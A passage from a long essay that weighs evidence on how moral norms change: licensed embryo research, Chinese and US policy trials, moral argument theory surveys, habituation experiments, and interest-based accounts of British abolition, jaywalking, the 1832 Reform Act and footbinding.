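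Licensed research did get something like a trial, though. Parliament made no decision for several years, so in 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary authority with lay members. It inspected clinics, approved projects and published yearly reports. MPs could see how regulated research worked before they voted on a law. During those years, Robert Winston, Alan Handyside and their colleagues developed a test for the sex of embryos, so that couples at risk of passing on certain diseases that affect boys could have a girl. They published a report of the first pregnancies in April 1990, days before the House of Commons voted.

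In February 1985 the Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell that would have prevented embryo research, though opponents later blocked it by using up the available time. In April 1990 it voted 364 to 193 to allow research. Votes against research fell by only 45 while votes for it rose by 298, so most of the swing came from MPs who had not voted on Powell's bill, including some who entered Parliament in 1987. Supporters of research had been better organised since 1985, and patients with infertility or inherited disease had lobbied MPs. A few years of licensed research may also have reassured some members, and the new test gave them a benefit to cite. The vote totals don't show how much of the change came from these effects and how much from better organisation.

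Patients, doctors and religious opponents all gave their views. Whether that included everyone affected depends partly on the moral question Parliament was trying to answer. If an embryo has interests, it was affected but could not be heard, and its defenders could only express their own beliefs about it.

### What governments do with formal trials

Historical cases are open to interpretation, so it helps to look at modern governments that run many deliberate trials. China is the largest example. Since the 1980s its ministries have usually tried a new policy in selected places before deciding whether to extend it nationwide. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang 2021) identifies 633 such experiments between 1980 and 2020 from 19,812 government documents, on subjects ranging from carbon trading to business licences. Of these, 53.9 percent became national policy. Most of the others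 stopped spreading, and few were explicitly cancelled.

The government's planning commission says the sites should be fairly representative. Wang and Yang found that in 80.7 percent of the experiments the sites were richer on average than the places left out. They attribute nearly half of this difference to careers and connections. Local officials with good prospects of promotion were more eager to take part, for example, and ministers favoured places where they had ties. Ministries also avoided places with recent unrest, where a policy might have been tested hardest.

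Local officials then tried to make the policies look good. They spent about 5 percent more in the relevant policy area during an experiment, and other places did not do the same when the policy went national. When judging whether a policy worked, the central government seems not to have fully allowed for this extra effort, or for luck. Wang and Yang found that if a participating county's revenue from land sales unexpectedly doubled for reasons unrelated to the policy, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. Replacing a local leader with a more ambitious one also raised the chance, by 7.1 percentage points for a typical increase in ambition.

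In one experiment, provinces began in 2003 to manage the finances of some counties directly, bypassing the cities in between, in the hope of faster growth. The first counties were mostly well off, and they benefited, so the experiment would have looked like a success if it had stopped after the first few years. But poorer counties that joined did worse than they would have otherwise, and Wang and Yang estimate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out over the whole country. The experiment had reached more than a thousand counties by the time it ended in 2015, and it never became national policy.

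China's experiments involve some learning, since nearly half of the policies that ministries thought promising went no further than the trial. But the number of new experiments peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) report in *Laboratories of Autocracy* that tighter central control since 2013 has reduced local adaptation, often at an economic cost. A change in how a government works can apparently reduce a society's capacity to learn from trials, even without any new technology.

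American cities are almost the opposite case, because their trials were sound but the results made little difference. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with a "nudge unit", a team that applies behavioural science to public services. In a typical trial, a city sent some residents a plainer letter about an unpaid fine and compared how many people paid. Acting on the results should have been easy, since the changes were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and the lawyers had already approved them. Years later, 14 of the 15 officials who mentioned the results remembered them correctly.

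The cities adopted the new version in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27 percent. Whether it had done better than the old approach made little difference. Cities adopted 25 percent of the versions that had done worse and 30 percent of those that had done better by a statistically significant margin. Adoption did rise with the size of the effect, from 17 percent in the bottom third of trials to 38 percent in the top third. With about 24 trials in each third, that gap could be chance, but it could equally be a real response that the sample was too small to confirm.

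Whether the city had already been sending some version of the letter predicted adoption much better. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of the 21 cases where they had, but when the trial had created a new letter, they kept it in only 6 of 52 cases and otherwise usually went back to sending nothing. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mostly to organisational inertia, since rewording a letter that already goes out takes much less effort than starting a new routine. When they asked city employees what would help, the employees ranked priority from decision-makers near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. The cities achieved about a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting everything that worked.

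These results make the fifth part of the test seem harder to pass than expected. A trial can fail to change anything even when nobody opposes the change and everyone involved knows the result. But the comparison with moral norms is loose. Almost nobody cares about a reminder letter, while legislatures debated slavery and Prohibition for years, so inertia is probably a smaller obstacle to major reforms. Distorted evidence is probably a larger one, because more people stand to gain from how others interpret it.

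### Scoring the cases

The table shows how each historical case scores on the five parts. Emancipation is split into its two stages because they score differently. The scores are judgments, and other readers of the same history could reasonably change several of them by one step.

| Case | People tried it | Someone observed results | Those affected got a hearing | Someone able to revise it judged the results | The judgment changed the norm |
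|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship, 1834–38 | Yes | Yes | Partly, through testimony and protest | Yes, Parliament and the colonial assemblies | Partly; fear of unrest also mattered |
| Free labour after 1838 | Yes | Yes, but mostly sugar | Partly, by refusing the terms | Yes | No for the ban on slavery; yes for labour and trade policy |
| Prohibition, 1920–33 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the time of repeal | Yes | Partly; the need for revenue also mattered |
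| Recombinant DNA, 1974 to early 1980s | Yes | Yes | Little, outside Cambridge | Yes, but the judges had a stake | Probably |
| Embryo research, 1984–90 | Licensed research yes, the 14-day limit no | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Unclear for research; no for the limit |

The cases do worst on the last column. Results had the most influence where people agreed on what they wanted but disagreed about how to get it, as with laboratory safety and, to a large extent, Prohibition. They had the least influence on whether slavery was acceptable and where to set the limit on embryo research. This supports the skeptic more than it first appears to, because it is easier to learn about rules concerning means than about values. But it does not show that drift, habituation or interests settled the questions of slavery and embryo research, since Mill and Warnock both relied on argument.

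These four cases can't show how common deliberate trial and error has been. They are included because people called them trials or ran them rather like trials, so they are likely to score better than most changes in values. They are also all recent, British or American, and unusually well documented. As with food taboos, a fair estimate would need cases chosen without regard to how they turned out, but many changes in norms probably left no inquiry, vote or minutes.

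## Whether people's moral views followed arguments or mere exposure

Historians can study only the changes that left records, but since the 1970s researchers have repeatedly asked ordinary people the same moral questions in large surveys. These surveys, together with laboratory experiments, let researchers compare three explanations of why moral opinion changes.

If arguments change people's moral views, a position should gain support when the arguments for it persuade more kinds of people than the arguments against it. If exposure changes them, whatever becomes familiar should gain support, even if the case for it is weak. If views change only because generations replace one another, adults should rarely change their minds, and average opinion should move as old people die and young people with different views replace them. These explanations can be combined, since people might settle their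 views by argument at twenty and then keep them for life out of habit.

### Scoring the arguments

The most developed theory of how reasons change moral opinion is moral argument theory, which Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling proposed in 2015. It starts from surveys about which considerations matter to people's moral judgments. Almost everyone cares about harm, fairness and liberty. Conservatives also care about loyalty, authority and purity, but liberals (in the American sense) care about these much less. An argument about harm can therefore persuade almost anyone, while an argument about purity persuades mainly conservatives.

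Even a small difference of this kind can shift opinion across a whole population. Suppose there are 200 liberals and 200 conservatives, each group is evenly split over same-sex marriage, and everyone hears one randomly chosen person argue for their view. In each group, about 50 opponents hear from a supporter and about 50 supporters hear from an opponent. If the arguments in favour persuade 20 percent of the liberal opponents and the arguments against persuade only 10 percent of the liberal supporters, ten liberals switch to support and five switch to opposition. If both kinds of argument persuade 20 percent of conservatives, ten conservatives switch each way. Supporters now outnumber opponents overall, so in the next round conservatives hear more arguments in favour than against and start to shift towards support as well.

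*Testing Moral Argument Theory in a Developing Country* (Souza, 2020) describes how Strimling, Irina Vartanova, Fredrik Jansson and Eriksson tested the theory in 2019. They chose 74 moral issues from the General Social Survey, a survey of Americans that has run since 1972. They then asked people which generic arguments, such as that someone would suffer or had acted unfairly, could justify each position. If 60 percent of participants thought a fairness argument could justify same-sex marriage and 10 percent thought it could justify opposing it, that argument would count 0.5 in favour. A position's score was the average over all the harm and fairness arguments, and could range from −1 to 1.

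The liberal position had the higher score on 64 of the 74 issues, and opinion moved towards the liberal position on 58. The scores accounted for about half of the variation in how quickly opinion changed (a correlation of roughly 0.7), which is a strong result for a theory that leaves out elections, court rulings and the economy. Jansson and Strimling (2025) report in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* that arguments from loyalty, authority and purity explained little. The theory also explains why opinion on some issues barely moves. Strimling told Stockholm University that opinion on euthanasia changes slowly because both sides have powerful arguments.

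Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling found the same pattern in answers to 108 British survey questions. Souza found it for 24 issues in Brazil, using scores from 462 Brazilians who answered an online questionnaire. Strimling co-supervised Souza's thesis, so none of these tests is fully independent of the people who proposed the theory.

### The same test in 94 societies

*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's largest test. It used 33 moral questions from two international survey programmes that began in the 1980s, and 965 people in the United States and Greece scored the arguments. The Greek and American scores were almost identical. In one programme, the correlation between the scores and the worldwide change in opinion was 0.87 across ten issues in 50 societies. In the other, it was 0.54 across fifteen issues in 14 societies,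 with a wide margin of error (0.04 to 0.83). Across all the data, the correlation was 0.63, so the scores accounted for about 40 percent of the variation between issues.

The table shows some of these issues. The last column uses the estimated rate of change to show where support would stand after ten years if it began at 50 percent.

| Opinion | Argument score | Support after ten years, from 50 percent |
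|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | 65 percent |
| Immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | 44 percent |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | 59 percent |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | 56 percent |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | 44 percent |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | 53 percent |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | 41 percent |

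Strimling and colleagues say the theory clearly failed to predict opinion on immigrants' rights. They suggest that as the number of migrants grew, people worried more about the economic and social consequences, which the theory leaves out. Opinion on beating children also moved in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. Acceptance rose slightly across the 35 countries with data, even though harm arguments clearly favour the people who object to it.

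Moral views moved faster in the predicted direction in societies where people relied more on harm and fairness relative to loyalty, authority and purity. The theory predicts this if such societies contain more people who can be persuaded only by arguments about harm and fairness.

### Other explanations for the correlation

The researchers collected the argument scores recently, after most of the change had taken place. Once a position has won, people may find it easier to think of good arguments for it. Men and women gave nearly the same scores, as did older and younger participants, and earlier work found little difference between people who held an opinion and people who rejected it. So participants probably weren't just favouring their own side. But they had all lived through the same change, and Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether the scores are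 stable over time.

A forecast would avoid this problem. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, checked how well argument scores would have predicted American opinion on 63 issues in 2018. Starting from 2010, the predictions were typically off by about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for extending past trends and 6.7 for assuming no change. Starting from 2016, the argument scores did no better than past trends. The 2010 predictions were made in hindsight, because the theory didn't exist in 2010 and nobody had scored the arguments. The group has published predictions for 102 opinions up to 2030, which will be a fairer test.

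The correlation could also arise without anyone being persuaded. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that as societies grow richer and safer, people care less about security and more about individual rights and self-expression. If so, positions that protect individuals would gain support everywhere and have high argument scores, even if the arguments didn't cause the change. An argument can also spread because it suits a group that is gaining power, as in Cofnas's account. Surveys record whether people agree with a position, but not why they agree.

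These studies also cover only a few recent decades and have less data from poorer countries than from rich ones. As Nautilus points out, the theory assumes that people can exchange ideas freely. That was not true of most societies before the twentieth century, so the results are weak evidence of how people came to condemn slavery. And because surveys count every respondent equally, they don't test Anderson's claim that argument alone rarely moves people who hold unaccountable power.

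Experiments provide more direct evidence that arguments can change minds. Jansson and Strimling asked 375 Americans for their opinions on nine issues before and after showing them short arguments. On universal healthcare, for example, one argument was that it was unfair for only the rich to have access to doctors, and another was that universal coverage would keep the country strong. The results supported the theory's main assumption, as arguments about harm and fairness swayed both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity swayed only conservatives.

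Earlier experiments had given mixed results, and this one can't show whether a few sentences have effects that last for years. Real debates may also affect conservatives differently than the theory predicts. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found in two American surveys that liberals who discussed politics more often held more liberal moral opinions, but they found little association among conservatives. Even among liberals, the association may only mean that people with firm opinions enjoy discussing them.

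### Whether adults change their minds

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested the assumption that adults revise their views at all. They used panel data, which come from interviewing the same people more than once. Between 2006 and 2014 the General Social Survey interviewed groups of Americans three times, at two-year intervals. Kiley and Vaisey compared two models on 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour:

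- In the *active updating* model, people revise their views in response to new information, and the revisions last.
- In the *settled dispositions* model, people form a fairly stable outlook early in life. Their answers vary around it because of mood, recent news or a misread question, but they soon return to it.

Researchers can use the third interview to tell the models apart. Suppose two people are asked in 2006, 2008 and 2010 whether divorce should be easier. Anna says no in 2006 and yes in 2008, while Ben says yes in 2006 and no in 2008. If both have settled views and their answers vary by chance, they are equally likely to say yes in 2010. If both changed their minds, Anna is much more likely than Ben to say yes in 2010.

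The results were mixed, but overall they fitted the idea of settled dispositions somewhat better. Most of the change between interviews was temporary or came from measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues. Vaisey and Kiley's follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), applied a different statistical method to more than 500 questions and found even stronger evidence that most answers reflect views people formed before adulthood.

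Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, questions whether adults are so stable. He points out that this conclusion comes from short panels, while a growing number of studies with longer panels have found changes after major life transitions. He used six long-running panels to develop a model that allows for both early influences and later change. Still, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* describes the field as having converged on the view that lasting change in adulthood is uncommon for most attitudes, although some people change a great deal.

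On some issues, however, generational replacement is too slow to explain the change. In the table, support for the view that homosexuality can be justified rises by about 15 points in a decade. If adult life lasts about sixty years, roughly a sixth of adults are replaced in that time. To produce the rise by replacement alone, the new adults would have to be about 90 percentage points more accepting than the people who died, with nearly all of the young and hardly any of the old approving. Faster turnover in countries with young populations would reduce the required gap, but it would still be very large, so many people must have changed their minds.

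The same calculation gives a different result for abortion, where support rises by only about 6 points. A 36-point gap between generations would be enough to explain that rise, and a smaller gap would be enough if some adults also changed their minds. Jansson and Strimling say that moral opinion in general has changed too fast for generational differences to explain. That seems right for gay rights but too strong for issues on which opinion has changed more slowly.

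The panel results also count less against moral argument theory than they seem to, because the theory requires only occasional persuasion. For support for a view to rise 6 percentage points in ten years, only about one person in forty, on net, has to change their mind during a four-year panel. Kiley and Vaisey could therefore be right that most people's views are settled, while the few who do change mostly move towards the side with the more widely persuasive arguments. Arguments may also persuade mainly teenagers and young adults. In that case average opinion would still follow the argument scores, but only as fast as one generation replaced another.

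### Getting used to what exists

Some of the clearest evidence of habituation comes from people's reactions to new rules. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, ran three field studies, one of them preregistered, comparing people's attitudes just before and just after a change took effect. San Franciscans faced a ban on plastic water bottles, Ontarians a ban on smoking in certain places, and Americans the presidency of Donald Trump. In all three cases, people rationalised the new situation more in the days just after it began than just before, emphasising its advantages and playing down its disadvantages.

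Nobody could have learned much about the results of these changes in a few days. Laurin's findings therefore weaken the common argument that a reform must have worked because people came to like it, since some of that approval would probably have come whether or not the reform worked.

How much people adjust depends on the situation. In two experiments, *Reactance Versus Rationalization* compared restrictions that were certain to take effect with identical ones that might not. People viewed the certain restrictions more favourably than a comparison group did, and the uncertain ones less favourably. This complicates trials, because if a government calls a new rule provisional, people may resent it more than they would if it were permanent, and if the government calls it permanent, they may approve of it before they know what it does. Responses to real decisions also vary. Association for Psychological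 Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* notes that support for abortion rights grew in the year after the American Supreme Court ruled in *Roe v. Wade*, but the court's ruling on same-sex marriage shifted attitudes less.

People also react less strongly to wrongdoing they have heard about before. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants, who judged a misdeed less harshly if they had already read the same description. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) tested this outside the laboratory by texting 607 Americans headlines about corporate misconduct, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, over 15 days. The participants then rated the misdeeds they had read about as less unethical than new ones. According to Vanderbilt University (2023), repetition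 reduced people's anger, and the less angry they were, the less unethical the behaviour seemed.

This supports the psychological claim about desensitisation that Cofnas relies on, but it does not show that a society's norms change this way. People who find the tenth report of animal cruelty less shocking may still want the law to forbid it. The effect could even work against reform, since a story may lose its force as campaigners keep repeating it.

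The third kind of evidence concerns what people believe others do. In *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018) varied how common selfish and generous behaviour was across nine experiments, and participants judged the same behaviour more moral when it was common. In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) told 2,671 participants across six studies that a behaviour was either common or uncommon. This changed participants' beliefs about both what people did and what people ought to do.

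The link also appears outside the laboratory. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* uses survey answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries about eight questionable behaviours, including cheating on taxes and casual sex. People generally found a behaviour easier to justify if they thought it was common. But this doesn't show that they were persuaded by how common they thought it was. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2023) found that people infer both that common behaviours are moral and that moral behaviours are common, so someone who sees nothing wrong with casual sex may therefore assume that many people have it.

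### Whether habituation can explain the direction of change

These experiments make it very likely that familiarity affects moral judgment, but they mostly measure effects over minutes or days. They also don't explain why a rare practice becomes common. People tend to treat common behaviour as moral, which should count against a practice while it is rare, so habituation alone should usually protect existing norms.

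Habituation has difficulty explaining why acceptance of same-sex relationships grew so quickly while they remained much less common than opposite-sex ones. A defender of habituation could reply that openness about these relationships, or acceptance itself, became common. This is plausible, but something still had to persuade the first people to be open or accepting. Arguments may have determined the direction of the change, with habituation speeding it up once enough people had changed their views.

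Neither explanation fits immigration well. Support for giving immigrants equal rights fell, even though arguments from fairness favoured those rights and more people should have got used to immigrants as their numbers grew. This doesn't rule out an effect of exposure, because living near more immigrants is not the same as living under a rule that gives them equal rights.

The evidence that arguments explain which moral opinions gained support in recent decades seems stronger than the evidence that habituation does. The comparison is not entirely fair to habituation, though, because nobody has yet scored how common or familiar each practice became and compared those scores with the argument scores on the same issues.

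### Why persuasion is not yet trial and error

If arguments caused much of the change, the skeptical view is weakened. But this gives less support to the idea that societies learned from experience, because people can reach a new view by reflection alone, as Huemer's reformers do. Someone can decide that same-sex couples should be able to marry because opposite-sex couples can, without knowing of any place that allows same-sex marriage.

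An argument becomes part of trial and error when it draws on the results of something people tried. For example, if one country allowed same-sex marriage, researchers followed the couples' children, and people elsewhere changed their minds because of the findings, those people would be learning from results. We can't tell from the argument scores whether people changed their minds this way or purely on principle, because participants only said whether a concern such as harm or fairness applied to a position, not whether the evidence for it came from a trial.

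The theory's categories also do not correspond to the difference between principles and results. Jansson and Strimling's fairness argument for same-sex marriage was that refusing it is discrimination, which people can judge without an experiment. Their argument from social order was that stable relationships support society and that marriage gives children stability. Researchers could check these claims about effects, yet the argument belongs to the type that, according to the theory, should persuade fewer people.

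Moral argument theory holds that opinion moves because people keep hearing the same kinds of reasons, which do not change as experience accumulates. If societies were often surprised by the results of new norms, we would expect some trends to slow down or reverse as the arguments changed. Strimling and colleagues instead found that the pattern of change across issues was fairly similar in earlier and later years, with a correlation of 0.66. This is evidence against frequent learning from results, but it is weak, because experience might have kept confirming the same arguments and a correlation of 0.66 leaves room for many issues to have changed course.

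The fall in support for immigrants' rights may be closer to trial and error than the changes the theory predicted correctly. If Strimling and colleagues are right about its cause, people reacted to what they thought immigration was doing to their societies. But those beliefs might have come from rumours or a few highly publicised crimes. The change of mind would count as learning only if it depended on immigration's actual effects, and opinion surveys alone can't establish that.

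## Whether the powerful decided which values prevailed

For most of history, a landlord had far more influence than a farm labourer over which norms prevailed. Opinion surveys don't measure this difference because they count each person's answer equally. Historians have tried to show in detail who gained from several well-known changes in norms and how those people brought them about.

### Who gained when Britain abolished slavery

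Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire. The historian Eric Williams, later the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, gave the best-known explanation by interests in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Slavery and the slave trade helped pay for Britain's industrial growth.
2. After American independence, Britain's sugar islands declined, because their soil was wearing out and foreign colonies grew sugar more cheaply.
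3. The planters came to depend on duties that kept foreign sugar out, so British consumers paid more for sugar than they needed to.
4. Manufacturers who wanted free trade turned against the planters.
5. Parliament therefore took away the planters' advantages in turn, starting with the slave trade, then slavery and finally the sugar duties.

Williams didn't deny that many abolitionists were sincere. He thought they won because economic change had weakened their opponents.

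In *Econocide* (1977), Drescher attacked the second step. He used trade figures to argue that Britain's slave colonies were growing before 1807 and accounted for a larger share of British trade than they had before the American Revolution. The slave uprising that began in 1791 in Saint-Domingue, later Haiti, had ruined Britain's main competitor in sugar. Britain had also captured Trinidad and part of Guiana, where planters had plenty of fertile land and wanted more slaves to work it. If Drescher is right, Britain gave up the slave trade as it was becoming more valuable.

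Williams still has defenders. David Ryden (2009) argues that by 1807 planters had produced too much sugar, and low prices left them less able to resist abolition. This might help explain why the Commons passed the bill so easily, by 283 votes to 16, but not why the campaign had begun twenty years earlier. Williams's argument fits 1833 better, when the sugar islands mattered less to the British economy. But the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that Britain's long campaign against the slave trade cost it nearly 2 percent of national income a year for about sixty years. Particular groups may have gained from the campaign, but it's hard to believe that the country did.

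In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his book *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown agrees with Drescher that the abolition movement arose when the slave trade was at its height. He explains the timing by politics. Earlier in the eighteenth century, people who learned about the trade were often horrified but did nothing. Nearly everyone with influence in the empire benefited from slavery, so nobody gained by raising the subject. During the quarrel that led to the American Revolution, however, slavery became something people in power could use to embarrass each other, as Americans blamed British slave merchants and the British blamed American planters.

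Opposing slavery then became useful to several groups for different reasons. Quakers had first given up slaveholding partly to reinforce what it meant to be a Quaker. Thomas Clarkson, the campaign's most important organiser, was in his twenties and hoped to make his name. Brown doesn't think these motives made anyone insincere, but he told 80,000 Hours that ideals alone would not have been enough and that the change had to seem useful to important people.

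Whether this supports the skeptical view depends on what counts as an interest. If a good reputation or a clear conscience counts, almost any change is driven by interests and the claim explains very little. Counting only gains that somebody could have identified beforehand, such as profits, land or votes, is more informative. By that standard, interests better explain why Parliament allowed the slave trade for so long than why it banned the trade.

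Powerful interests did affect the abolitionists' tactics. In 1806 they persuaded Parliament to ban British traders from supplying slaves to foreign and newly conquered colonies by presenting the ban as a way to weaken Britain's wartime rivals. Planters in the older British islands could support the ban because it held back their competitors.

After 1807 the abolitionists also seem to have learned from failure, though they changed their policies and not their view of slavery. According to Brown, they expected slavery to decline steadily once planters could not import more people. When it didn't, they proposed a register of slaves to catch smuggling, and then measures to make slavery milder. The planters refused to cooperate in any meaningful way, so the abolitionists demanded first gradual and then immediate emancipation.

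Enslaved people added to the pressure. Tens of thousands rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831. Soldiers crushed the rebellion and courts had more than 300 people executed, but the rebellion persuaded many in Britain that keeping slavery would mean more revolts. The Reform Act of 1832 then removed some of the parliamentary seats that planters and merchants had controlled, and emancipation followed a year later.

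Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century if Britain had not acted. He says no country abolished it independently of Britain's example or force. Haiti is an obvious exception, but British pressure helped end the slave trades of Portugal, France and the Netherlands. Their bans are therefore poor evidence that each country learned on its own that the trade was wrong.

### How motorists won the streets

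The people who changed the norms of American city streets are easier to identify, because they described their aims in speeches and trade journals. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007), an article adapted from Norton's book *Fighting Traffic*, explains that in 1910 most people thought a street was open to anyone who didn't endanger or obstruct others. Children played in the road, adults crossed where they liked, and judges and juries usually blamed the driver for an accident. Norton says in 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch* that by 1923 motor vehicles were killing 17,000 to 18,000 people a year, three quarters of them pedestrians.

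That year 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law that would have required every car to have a device that shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. The limit would have made cars much less worth buying. Local motoring businesses paid for a huge campaign against the proposal, and voters rejected it by about seven to one. The scare convinced the wider industry that it had to change what people thought streets were for.

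Motoring groups used ridicule, spreading the word "jaywalker" for people who crossed in the wrong place. A "jay" was a country bumpkin. Boy Scouts handed jaywalkers cards explaining their offence, and at a safety parade in New York a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. In Los Angeles, a commission dominated by motoring interests hired the researcher who drafted the city's strict traffic code of 1925. The local automobile club then advertised the new rules on every radio station in the city, and police blew whistles at offenders so that bystanders would laugh at them. Other cities copied the code.

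The industry also changed how newspapers reported deaths. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, gave reporters blank forms for recording accidents. It used the completed forms to assign fault and sent its statistics back to the papers. Before the first forms had come back, George Graham, who proposed the scheme, announced that pedestrians were to blame in most cases. By November 1924 the magistrate of New York's traffic court had noticed that it was fashionable to attribute 70 to 90 percent of accidents to jaywalking, and he suspected the industry was behind it. Norton found "jaywalking" or another form of the word in 124 articles in five large newspapers in 1924, compared with 119 in all the years up to 1922.

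People were still observing results, as deliberate trial and error requires, but an organisation with a stake in the answer was now deciding what they meant. A city that relied on the organisation's figures would have concluded that it should control pedestrians, even if slower cars would have saved more lives.

Norton shows clearly that the industry wanted this change and worked for it, but less clearly that the campaign caused it. The number of cars on American roads nearly tripled during the 1920s, so many voters had their own reasons to want fast streets. Fast drivers could also frighten people off the roads without any publicity. The new norm may therefore have served the growing number of drivers as much as the manufacturers. Children, who could not vote, gained least from it. According to 99% Invisible, about half of the pedestrians killed in cities were under sixteen.

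### Riots and the vote in 1832

In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began a wave of riots that spread across much of southern and eastern England. Landless and badly paid, they burned haystacks and smashed the threshing machines that were replacing them. The riots ended in the spring of 1831, just before a general election that was effectively a referendum on parliamentary reform. At most 3 percent of the English population could vote. The Whigs wanted to give the vote to more men of property, and the Tories opposed this.

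The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that rulers share power when they fear a revolution. They could promise the poor money instead, but once the danger had passed they could break the promise, whereas the vote is harder to take back. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested this idea on the election of 1831:

1. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies.
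2. They compared the share of seats that the Whigs and their Radical allies won in places with more and fewer riots. They allowed for each constituency's earlier results, its economy and whether a patron controlled it.
3. Riots might have been more common where voters already leaned one way. Aidt and Franck therefore made a second estimate from each constituency's walking distance to Sevenoaks, the village where the riots began. The riots spread along the roads, so places closer to Sevenoaks had more of them for reasons that probably had little to do with party politics.

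In Aidt and Franck's simple comparison, each additional riot nearby raised the Whig share of seats by 0.47 percentage points, or about 4.5 points for the average constituency, which had 9.5 riots nearby. The Whig share rose by 13.7 points, from 42.9 to 56.6 percent, so the riots would explain about a third of the rise (Aidt and Franck say about half). When they matched similar constituencies, having more than one riot nearby added about 14 points. The estimate based on distance is much larger, at 2.5 points per riot, or about 24 points for the average constituency. That would imply that the Whig share would have fallen by about 10 points without the riots, which makes the smaller estimates easier to believe.

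The direction of the effect seems fairly secure. The riots do not predict how the same places voted in 1830, before nearly all the riots happened, and riots more than 50 kilometres away made no clear difference. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that threats of revolution also led to reform elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

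It is less certain that fear was the reason. Election results can't show whether a farmer whose haystack had burned voted for reform because he was frightened or because the riots had made him notice how poor his labourers were.

Peaceful campaigning mattered as well. In March 1831, before the election, the Commons had passed an early version of the bill by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck's *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize* found that petitions and public meetings influenced this vote more than violence did. Petitions can show politicians how much people care, because organising one takes effort. Riots in towns had some effect on the vote. Rural riots moved voters but not MPs, perhaps because most MPs did not live in their constituencies. MPs were also more likely to support the bill if their county stood to gain seats.

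After the farm labourers' riots of 1830, the courts had 19 rioters hanged and sent nearly 500 to Australia. The Reform Act of 1832 increased the electorate from 2 or 3 percent of the population to between 4 and 6 percent, mostly by adding men with property or substantial tenancies. The labourers did not get the vote, and most had to wait until 1884.

### Why families stopped binding girls' feet

For centuries many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet, usually starting at about five to eight years old, so that the bones broke and the feet stayed small. The girls suffered severe pain and often lasting disability. The practice then disappeared in a few decades.

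The political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) explains this as the end of a convention that families could not easily abandon alone. If all the other families in an area bound their daughters' feet, a girl with natural feet would struggle to find a husband, so even parents who hated the custom kept to it. From the 1870s, reformers formed societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Once enough families had joined, a girl with natural feet could find a husband. Mackie cites figures from a rural area south of Beijing, where footbinding fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899, and to almost nothing by 1919.

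In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argue that families bound girls' feet mainly to keep restless children sitting at their work. They interviewed about 1,800 elderly women from villages across China, many with bound feet. As girls, many had spent long hours spinning, weaving or doing other handwork that their families used or sold. When factories began to make thread and cloth more cheaply, the girls' handwork was worth less to their parents, and families gave up binding.

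In an earlier study of 7,314 rural women, Bossen and Gates, working with Melissa Brown, found little sign that bound feet helped women marry into richer families. This undermines the popular idea that parents bound their daughters' feet to get them a better marriage, but it weakens Mackie's argument less. If nearly all the girls in an area have bound feet, none of them gains an advantage from it, but a girl with unbound feet could still have worse marriage prospects.

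If Bossen and Gates are right, binding should have ended first where factory goods replaced handwork, whether or not anyone made pledges. If Mackie is right, it should have collapsed wherever enough families pledged, even if handwork still paid. These predictions are hard to test separately because a new railway could bring cheap cloth and reformers to the same village in the same few years. Bossen and Gates doubt that the campaigns, which were strongest in cities, reached most villages. Their explanation seems more convincing for poor rural families, and Mackie's for families that didn't need their daughters' labour.

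In both accounts, adults decided whether to bind girls' feet, and the girls had no say. In Mackie's account, most parents would have been glad to stop if others did, so reform did not require one group to defeat another. Bossen and Gates describe parents who gained from footbinding and stopped when the gain disappeared.

### How selfish people could correct a harmful norm

In the evidence so far, interests play a large role. Change driven by interests may still have corrected errors, even though the skeptic's argument doesn't count it as learning. The philosopher Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) gives a good reason to think so.

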